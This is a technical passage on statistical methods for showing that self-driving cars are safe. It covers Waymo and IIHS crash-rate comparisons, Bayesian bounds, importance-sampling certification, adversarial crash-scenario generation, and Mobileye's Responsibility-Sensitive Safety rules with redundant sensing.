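Human crash rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven, and both need adjusting before they can be compared with a robotaxi's. Waymo's researchers restrict the benchmark to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the service runs, and weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes how the service began in parts of San Francisco where crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch it moved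 towards denser districts, and the benchmark for the streets it used rose to more than 30% above the average. A comparison with the unweighted county rate would have overstated the cars' relative safety early on and understated it later.

Another adjustment covers human crashes that are not reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. No plausible figure for unreported crashes would eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are not adjusted this way.

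Some differences remain between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the available mileage data are annual averages, so researchers cannot match the benchmark to the hours when Waymo drives. Human drivers also use older cars on average, with fewer safety features. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven vehicles of model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 90% lower than the rate for these newer vehicles and 92% lower than the rate for vehicles of all ages, so vehicle age explains little of the gap.

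Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which could partly explain their lower injury rate, since an empty car has no passenger to injure. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries. That is a good argument against empty cars being the main explanation, though they may still contribute.

### The Insurance Institute's figure

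In July 2026, an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. That figure appears in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and in the abstract of the study itself, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It also matches the underlying rates that Smart Cities Dive reports, which are 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Some press reports give the reduction as 65%.

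The study covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars travelled about 50 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents to NHTSA, so the researchers had to find the crashes that a human driver would have reported to the police. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes from all companies. A deployed airbag made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

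With 64 crashes, chance alone gives the 68% reduction an interval of roughly 60% to 76%. That interval leaves out the uncertainty in judging which crashes a reasonable person would report. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 driverless Waymo crashes. A mistake that large is unlikely, but smaller ones could change the 68% figure by several percentage points.

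Injury crashes were 81% less frequent in the study, close to the 82% on Waymo's hub. The overall figure is lower mostly because it also includes crashes that only damaged property. The two results are not fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that companies file and on mileage that Waymo supplies. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This difference supports the explanation for the many front-to-rear crashes in Waymo's data.

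The institute's and Waymo's results agree less well for single cities. The gap is widest in Austin, where the institute found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, but the institute's sample there was small. In San Francisco, the institute found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different crash severities and dates, but where the cars drive probably matters too. The institute used regional mileage, and a fleet that concentrates on the busiest districts will look worse against a regional average.

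Only Waymo has published its mileage, so no crash rate is available for other companies. The institute counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, which ran robotaxis during the study period, and 10 for Zoox, which builds its own robotaxi, but these counts don't show which company was safer. Ten crashes would be a good record by human standards over five million miles but a bad one over one million.

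### Adding prior knowledge

The zero-failure bound uses only a car's mileage. Bayesian inference can also include what else engineers know about the car. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody knows the full shape of that distribution for a robotaxi, and a prior chosen for convenience can determine the estimated failure rate.

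Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues have applied a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, to the road testing of autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it. For example, an assessor might believe with probability θ that a car's failure rate meets its design target of at most ε per mile. The claim to be supported is the weaker one that the rate is at most p, where p is greater than ε.

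After n miles without a failure, the worst case is easy to find. Among the rates that meet the target, ε itself makes a clean record least likely, so the worst-case distribution places all of θ there. The remaining probability goes just above p, because that is where an unacceptable car has the best chance of a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

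Suppose p is the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and the design target is a tenth of that, or 0.11. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical fleet with Waymo's mileage and no deaths.

| Prior belief that the car meets its target | Confidence after 271.3 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 519 million |
| 50% | 94% | 297 million |
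| 90% | 99% | 75 million |

An assessor who is already 90% sure needs little more than a quarter of the miles in the RAND calculation. One who is only 50% sure needs more miles than in that calculation, and if θ is zero, no number of miles is enough. The Bayesian method can require more miles even though it adds information because its 95% means something different. The classical 95% describes the testing procedure, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular fleet, calculated for the worst distribution that the assessor's belief permits.

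If the assessor allows that the car might be perfect, a single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst case puts all of θ on a failure rate of zero, which the death rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to add a floor, a failure rate that no real car could beat. With a floor of 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor who started at 90% ends at 61% after one death in 271.3 million miles, instead of 99%. Raising the floor to the design target brings the figure back up to 93%. The two results differ only because of the assumed limit on how good a car can be, and few assessors would have strong grounds for either assumption.

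The prior also needs evidence. Waymo cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulated cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but turning it into a θ of 50% or 90% takes judgement. The evidence also comes from a simulator, so using it for the prior reintroduces errors in modelling the car and its surroundings.

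### When the software changes

Both calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many releases of its software, and its published comparisons pool almost all of those miles. The company points out that researchers have long studied features such as automatic emergency braking by pooling data from several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles would make every comparison less precise. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but less suitable for deciding whether the latest release is safe.

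If a new release tripled the rate of injury crashes, and vehicles running it drove ten million miles before anyone noticed, it would cause about 13 extra crashes. The pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, a change that someone looking only at the total would barely see.

Judging the release only on its own miles leaves too little data to bound its fatality rate tightly. After 20 million miles without a death, the upper bound is 15 per 100 million miles, almost fourteen times the national rate. Injury crashes are more informative. Human drivers would have about 75 in that distance and Waymo's cars about 13, so it would soon be clear that the release was still better than a human driver. But it would be hard to tell if the release were 50% worse than its predecessor. It would then have about 20 injury crashes, and an unchanged release has a 6% chance of having at least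 that many.

With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can carry over some of the old evidence, provided that somebody can say how much. If the assessor is 90% sure after an update that the new release meets the design target in the example, the release must drive another 75 million clean miles before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is no worse than the national rate. At five million miles a week, that takes about three and a half months, and the company may well update the software again before then.

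Waymo approves each release through a separate process. It tests the candidate against its own acceptance criteria and documents the argument in a safety case, a structured explanation of why a system is safe enough to deploy. The crash record is then used to check whether that process has worked in the past. This arrangement is sensible, but the statistical evidence on the hub applies directly only to earlier releases. It applies to the current release only if we assume that the approval process catches regressions.

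Distribution shift similarly limits what the record can show. The cities in the data get little or no snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate result.

### Failures that hit many cars at once

Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but robotaxis that run the same software can have common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several vehicles or components fail together. In December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, because the software had misjudged how the truck would move. A few minutes later another Waymo hit the same truck. Waymo corrected the software and recalled the earlier version in February 2024. More recent cases include Waymo's recall over flooded roads, Zoox's recall over smoke in July 2026, and the mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan.

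The Poisson model assumes that crashes occur independently, which is wrong when many crashes share a common cause. For example, a defect might trigger on average once in 500 million miles of fleet driving and cause 50 fatal crashes each time. The long-run rate would be 10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about nine times the US death rate. Yet the fleet would have a 58% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without one of these crashes, compared with about one in 600 billion if the crashes were independent. An assessor could therefore learn very little about such a defect from aclean record of that length.

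More miles strengthen the evidence slowly, and for some causes of failure miles are the wrong unit. Kalra and Paddock named cyberattacks as a risk that autonomous vehicles might introduce. Opportunities for a city-wide attack, power cut or flood depend on how long the service has run in that city, and doubling the number of cars adds miles without adding years. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, for a total of roughly fifteen city-years by mid-2026. Even if no city-wide failure of a given kind had occurred in that time, the record would only rule out a frequency above about one in five city-years.

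A larger fleet also makes each common-cause failure worse, so a developer needs a separate argument about these failures. That argument could rest on tests that deliberately cut the network connection or flood a road, or on limits on how many cars receive an update on the same day. If only 5% of a fleet runs the new release at first, a defect in it can affect only those cars, and the rest keep driving on software with a longer record.

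### Harms that no crash count includes

Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touched one of its cars. This matches police data, which normally leave out vehicles that were not hit. But if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison omits the crash even if the robotaxi contributed to it. It does include crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road.

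A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine or an ambulance may do serious harm without hitting anything. A fleet that stops across a city may do the same by holding up traffic and emergency services. The crash rates above do not measure these events, which need their own definition of failure and their own unit, such as minutes of delay to emergency vehicles.

The comparison also excludes miles driven with a person behind the wheel. If a test car brakes hard and injures its safety driver, the injury is a result of developing the robotaxi, but the driverless record does not include it. Supervised driving accounted for 25 of the 89 reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study.

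### What regulators require

NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It does not require them to report mileage, so the regulator cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports. The order also sets no maximum crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo, want developers to release mileage in enough detail for others to check their results. IIHS also wants better federal data, and Teoh and colleagues consider their method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. The federal motor vehicle safety standards set performance tests for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. Passing these tests does not bound how often an automated driver will crash.

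UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. This is a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with average human drivers, who are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but it specifies no failure probability or confidence level.

The European Union came closer to setting a number in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They mention 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but allow a manufacturer to justify a different measure. At Kalra and Paddock's average speed of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the current American rate. Showing that a fleet meets the EU criterion from mileage alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 750 million miles without a death.

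## Bounding rare failures by targeted simulation

Most simulated trips are as uneventful as real ones, so a tester can simulate 10,000 runs of a system that fails on average once in 10,000 and see no failure. Importance sampling, which He and colleagues recommend for very low risks, gives more information from the same number of runs. The tester oversamples dangerous scenarios and counts each failure as less than one to compensate.

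### Importance weights

Suppose a delivery drone fails in one run out of 10,000, always because a strong gust hits it just before landing. Such gusts occur in one run out of 1,000, so the drone fails in a tenth of them. The tester draws half of the simulated runs from ordinary operation and the other half only from gusty landings. Each scenario x has an importance weight, a density ratio like the one He and colleagues suggest for correcting a simulator:

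w(x) = frequency of x in real use / frequency of x in the test

The targeted half of the runs produces each gusty landing 1,000 times as often as real use does. Averaging this with the ordinary half gives a factor of 500.5, so a failure in a gusty landing has a weight of 1/500.5, or about 0.002. Roughly half of all runs are gusty landings and a tenth of those fail, so about 5% of runs end in failure. Multiplying that rate by the weight gives 0.05 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁴, the true failure rate.

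Plain sampling also gives the right rate on average, but its estimates vary much more from one test to the next. An ordinary run counts as 1 with probability 10⁻⁴ and otherwise as 0, which gives a variance of about 10⁻⁴. In the mixed test, the variance is 0.05 × 0.002² − (10⁻⁴)², or about 1.9×10⁻⁷, which is roughly 500 times smaller. After 10,000 runs, the typical error is as large as the failure rate with plain sampling, but only about 4% of the rate with the mixed test.

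The ordinary half of the runs almost never produces a failure, but it is included in case the tester is wrong about where the failures are. If every run were a gusty landing, a drone that also fails in fog would get the same estimate as one that doesn't. If the test included fog, but much too rarely, a single failure in fog would have an enormous weight and could dominate the estimate.

Statisticians call the combination of targeted and ordinary sampling a defensive mixture. If the targeted share is α, the test produces every scenario at least 1 − α times as often as real use does, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for the drone.

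### From a candidate safe set to an upper bound

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) turn weighted estimates of this kind into a guarantee in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a machine satisfies its specification. For a car following another, it might contain every combination of speeds and distance from which the follower can still brake in time. Engineers can calculate such a set from a simplified model, but in a more realistic model the machine may fail from some of the same starting conditions. The method therefore treats the calculated set as a candidate and bounds the probability that starting conditions drawn from it lead to failure.

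One of the paper's co-authors works for the assurance company DNV, whose *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* divides the procedure into finding, targeting and certifying.

To find the dangerous starts, the tester simulates some of them and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried point from results nearby and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Failure counts as 1 and success as 0, so a prediction near 0.5 marks the boundary between them. The next start to simulate is usually the one with the lowest value of

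|prediction − 0.5| − κ × uncertainty

This rule favours points close to the boundary and points where the prediction is uncertain, and κ sets the balance. The tester occasionally picks a start at random instead, so that the search does not get stuck on one stretch of the boundary.

To target the tests, the tester encloses the region of predicted failure in a simple many-sided shape and samples uniformly within it. These samples form the targeted part of a defensive mixture.

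Certification uses N runs drawn from the mixture. The exact formulas for counting failures no longer apply, because a failed run counts for its weight and not for one. Dietrich and colleagues instead adapt an empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, given the variance in the data. With confidence 1 − δ,

failure probability ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

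Here Z̄ is the total weight of the failed runs divided by N, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α). A good search shrinks the middle term by making V small. The bound is looser if the search is poor, but it still holds, because the proof does not assume that the Gaussian process found the failures.

### Cruise control and a quadrotor

The first experiment simulates a car with adaptive cruise control, which has to brake when the car ahead does. Dietrich and colleagues calculated the candidate set by optimistically assuming that the car can brake at 8 m/s², then ran simulations in which it brakes at only 3 m/s². This increases the stopping distance from 72 km/h from 25 metres to 67 metres. In 100 million ordinary runs, with starting states spread evenly over the candidate set, 0.845% ended in a collision. The failures lay in a small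 region near the edge of the set.

For this system, Dietrich and colleagues report that ten times as many runs cut the gap between the bound and the true failure rate about tenfold with targeted sampling, but only about threefold with plain sampling and the usual binomial bound. Changing α made almost no difference.

The second system is a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. It must rise above 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above that height, and not exceed 1.5 metres during the five-second run. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and a confidence level of 99.9999%, targeted sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, and plain sampling gave 1.43%. The reference rate, from 100 million ordinary runs, was 1.37%. The learned failure region missed some of the failures, and a higher α would have made the method rely on that region more heavily.

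The improvement is modest, and luck may account for part of it. At these settings the last two terms of the formula add at least 0.02 percentage points even after a perfect search, so a bound only 0.01 points above the reference rate suggests that the weighted average came out slightly low. The million runs also exclude those used to find the failure region. More importantly, both systems fail about once in a hundred runs, so neither experiment tests the method on failures rare enough to need it. Plain sampling works well at that rate, since a million ordinary quadrotor runs contain some 13,700 failures.

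### The price of allowing for surprises

Applying the formula to the drone illustrates how the method performs at lower rates. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes each test produces exactly the expected number of failures. The true failure rate is 1.00×10⁻⁴.

| Runs | Failures in plain test | Upper bound, plain | Failures in mixed test | Upper bound, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.74×10⁻⁴ | 500 | 18.3×10⁻⁴ |
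| 100,000 | 10 | 1.70×10⁻⁴ | 5,000 | 2.76×10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 100 | 1.18×10⁻⁴ | 50,000 | 1.18×10⁻⁴ |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1.05×10⁻⁴ | 500,000 | 1.02×10⁻⁴ |

At 10,000 runs the mixed test has by far the better estimate, but its upper bound is almost four times as high because of the last term of the formula. Every failure in the test weighs 0.002, but W is 2 because the formula has to allow for failures outside the suspect region, which would each weigh 2. The last term shrinks tenfold with every tenfold increase in runs, so the bound can converge quickly even though it starts much higher. That rate probably also explains the fast convergence in the cruise-control experiment.

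Whatever the value of α, the last term is at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence. Certifying a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ therefore takes more than 86,000 runs even after a perfect search, whereas 29,956 ordinary runs are enough if none fails. So the method suits a developer who wants a tight bound for a system that fails occasionally, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to certify a nearly flawless one. Some of these runs are needed only because the Bernstein inequality is loose, and a sharper inequality could eliminate them. The rest are unavoidable, because only the ordinary runs can reveal failures that nobody suspected, and they do so no faster than plain sampling.

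A tester who knows more about the other scenarios can get a much tighter bound. If every scenario except gusty landings belonged to a verified region like that of He and colleagues, the tester could use all 10,000 runs to simulate gusty landings. About 1,000 would fail, and the upper bound would be 1.05×10⁻⁴. Plain sampling would need ten million runs to reach the same bound.

### Training virtual drivers to cause crashes

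Importance sampling is harder to apply to traffic because a scenario consists of many decisions, and its weight is the product of one factor for each decision. A driver who makes a decision every tenth of a second makes 200 in twenty seconds. If the test changes the probability of each by only 5%, the scenario's weight can reach 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, the variance caused by such weights has confined many methods to short scenarios with few vehicles.

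One remedy is to leave almost all the decisions as they are in real traffic. An early version, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), used handcrafted rules to choose when another driver should do something dangerous. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced the rules with a neural network. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, while all the other vehicles drive normally.

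Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, normally works poorly for this task because so few moments in an episode affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues deleted the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data did not.

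In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58×10⁻⁷ of 400-metre episodes with ordinary traffic and in 3.21×10⁻³ of episodes with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. But estimating the crash rate to within 30% took only about 2,100 times fewer tests with the trained traffic, 91,000 on average compared with 190 million. These figures imply about 290 crashes with the trained traffic and 30 with ordinary traffic. More crashes are needed with the trained traffic because they are weighted unequally, and a few with large weights can dominate the average.

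Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. These reductions by factors of more than 100,000 reflect how quickly the estimate converges and do not set an upper bound on the crash rate. Suppose the car's software also froze in one test out of a thousand, whatever the traffic did. This fault would be hundreds of times more frequent than the crashes the test was measuring, but 156 tests would have an 86% chance of missing it.

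### Crash generators

Much of the later work finds failures for developers to study but doesn't estimate how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In each run, a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random errors shifted its perceived position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate at 95% confidence. A reinforcement-learning search then found position errors that caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second search, which repeatedly retrained a generative model on the most dangerous examples, caused collisions in 3.1%.

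The second search's result is arguably more worrying despite its lower percentage, because its failures were more varied and came from errors about as likely as those in ordinary runs. The first search relied on far less probable errors and tended to repeat a single pattern. In four of the second search's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

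A generated crash is also less informative if no real driver would have caused it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that making surrounding vehicles behave in extreme ways, without regard to what the tested car can handle, gives highly erroneous results. It also cites an analysis that found many failures on the CARLA Leaderboard, a leading simulator benchmark, were not the tested car's fault.

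*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with CrashSim, a generator that looks up similar real crashes and imitates how they developed. In two earlier generators, the other vehicle typically kept accelerating into the collision. In real crashes, emergency reactions such as braking take up 32% of the sequence. Using real examples raises this share from 12% to 22% in CrashSim, so its simulated drivers still react less than real ones.

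Peng and colleagues used it to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst of five driving planners was 0.08 in ordinary scenes and 0.58 in the generated ones, so the collection separates strong planners from weak ones well. Its mix of crash types is also close to that of real crashes. But estimating a failure probability would require knowing how often each situation arises in driving, including situations that human drivers handle without trouble but a planner might not.

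*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects 118 test cases from 55,920 ordinary driving segments and 90 crashes, all recorded with human drivers, and weights them to match their frequency in real driving. The small number makes it practical to rebuild each case on a test track. But 118 independent trials without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above 2.5%, so any much stronger claim depends on the weights and on the human crash rates that the paper uses as a reference. The paper also excludes single-vehicle crashes, so the result does not cover a car that drives off an empty road.

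### Missed regions, wrong frequencies and absent causes

A sampler that learns from the failures it has already found can miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this on a problem with only two variables and three separate failure regions. One existing method repeatedly missed the third region, so its estimate of the failure probability was biased. Sampling from a distribution with heavier tails made that region easier to find. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem with a version of their network trained only on traffic it had generated. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by generating the training traffic with a fixed policy.

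Even a complete search gives the wrong answer if the operating distribution is wrong. If gusty landings made up one run in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the drone's failure rate would be 10⁻³, more than eight times the bound that a million runs appeared to support. Once somebody notices the error, the tester can recalculate the result from the stored runs, because only the numerator of each weight changes. In the cruise-control experiment, the operating distribution was uniform over the candidate set. Speeds and distances in real traffic are not uniformly distributed, so 0.845% is not an estimate of how often such a car would crash on a road.

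Importance sampling reduces only the statistical error. It can't correct for a simulator that leaves out the cause of a failure, such as ice on the drone's rotors. DNV therefore makes the guarantee conditional on an adequate simulator and an appropriate operating distribution.

### Finding faults and measuring risk

Developers of self-driving cars often choose test scenarios for their difficulty and record how many the car passes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this record does not show when to stop testing or how much risk remains. Even testing every scenario on a list does not give a probability of failure. To calculate one, a tester has to multiply the failure rate in each class of scenario by how often that class occurs in use, then add up the results.

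Finding more faults does not always make a car safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding and fixing only such faults would barely reduce the risk.

They also show that targeted testing can be worse than random testing at finding a fault. Suppose a tester divides driving into 100 classes and runs 100 tests in each, and the car has a single fault that causes failure in 1% of the scenarios in one class. The tester has a 63% chance of finding it. If that class makes up a thousandth of real driving, random testing with the same total of 10,000 scenarios would have only about a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the class makes up a tenth of real driving, random testing is almost certain to find the fault, which also matters more in this case.

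Zhao and colleagues also propose checking the simulator against real data. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the real and simulated rates are within two percentage points of each other, and the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes. Another 50,000 simulated scenarios then narrow the estimate of the simulated rate to between 2.7% and 3.0%.

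The narrow interval applies to the simulator's failure rate. Adding the permitted discrepancy of two percentage points raises the upper limit for the real car to about 5.0%, which is also the upper limit from the 500 real scenarios alone. The check against real data is even weaker for rarer failures, because a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evidence about the simulator's physics and how well it was developed to count alongside the test results.

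## Formal driving rules with redundant sensing

Road mileage and simulation are both ways to sample a car's driving decisions and count what goes wrong. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed using formal rules to prove that the decisions are safe, and statistics only for sensing errors. They call the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

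"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts from a human rate of one death per million hours of driving and assumes that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Confirming that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, after every change to the planning software. The paper also rejects simulation as a substitute for road testing, because a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly may still be wrong about the next. The new policy may include an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

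### The following distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A driver should not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes at B, while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes at b. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

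Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which the rear car covers in two seconds at 20 m/s.

The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the one ahead is by induction over time. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to d, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d, this response ends without contact, and the same argument applies from the new safe state. The proof holds whatever the driver ahead does, as long as that driver brakes no harder than B and does not reverse.

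A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and two cars can collide only if both distances are too small. The car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in dense traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to check the rules for cars driving one behind another. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The paper also translates the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

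### Blameless driving and collisions

If its sensors and brakes work as assumed, a car that follows RSS never causes a collision, but it may still be involved in one. On a motorway, a car with vehicles on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such positions only by staying off the road. Collisions disappear only if everyone follows the rules.

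A failure under RSS is therefore a different event from a crash in Waymo's record, which includes crashes regardless of fault. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light at a crossing, and an approaching car is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. A developer could truthfully report no failures of the driving policy even if pedestrians died this way. RSS could at most supply what He and colleagues call a verified region, covering the scenarios where other people behave as assumed, and the other scenarios would still need sampling.

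Under the rules, nobody is responsible for some collisions. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits the stationary vehicle. The car that swerved hit nothing, and the car behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from anything in front of it.

### Why three sensing systems need less data

The proof assumes that the car senses the road correctly. Sensing errors include misses, where a dangerous situation looks safe, and ghosts, where a safe situation looks dangerous and the car may brake hard in front of another vehicle. Developers can test for both using recordings, which they can reuse after a software update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose recording human drivers, assuming that the automated car's own driving has little effect on what its sensors encounter.

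The recordings would still have to cover a billion hours and be labelled. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* that labelling enough images to show better-than-human safety would cost €1.16 trillion or more, about a third of Germany's GDP.

Mobileye's solution was to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide, so that an error requires at least two of them to be wrong at once. Suppose each has a probability of at most p of a miss, and any two miss together at most c times as often as independent subsystems would. Each of the three pairs then contributes at most cp², which makes 3cp² for misses. Ghosts add the same amount:

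probability of a dangerous sensing error ≤ 6cp²

If the subsystems are fully independent, c is 1, and a target of 10⁻⁹ allows each subsystem an error probability of 1.3×10⁻⁵. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data are enough, or three million miles instead of thirty billion, though these are order-of-magnitude figures. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound requires 230,000 failure-free hours per subsystem, compared with three billion if the system is tested as a whole, so redundancy cuts the requirement by a factor of about 13,000.

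Two subsystems would not be enough for this. If the car brakes when either one detects danger, a miss requires both to fail, but either can produce a ghost. If the car brakes only when both agree, a ghost requires both to fail, but either can cause a miss. A majority vote among three protects against both errors when one subsystem is wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar vote between sensor channels, and notes that BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a slightly more complicated design. But the vote needs its own safety case. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that voting and handover between redundant systems can fail in new ways, and a fault in the voting software could defeat all three subsystems.

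### What a shared cause does to the product

If two sensing channels each miss a danger with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour and fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the joint probability is about 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times higher.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per hour | Joint failures if each channel fails a tenth as often |
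|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0×10⁻⁸ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 2.0×10⁻⁸ | 1.1×10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 1.0×10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |

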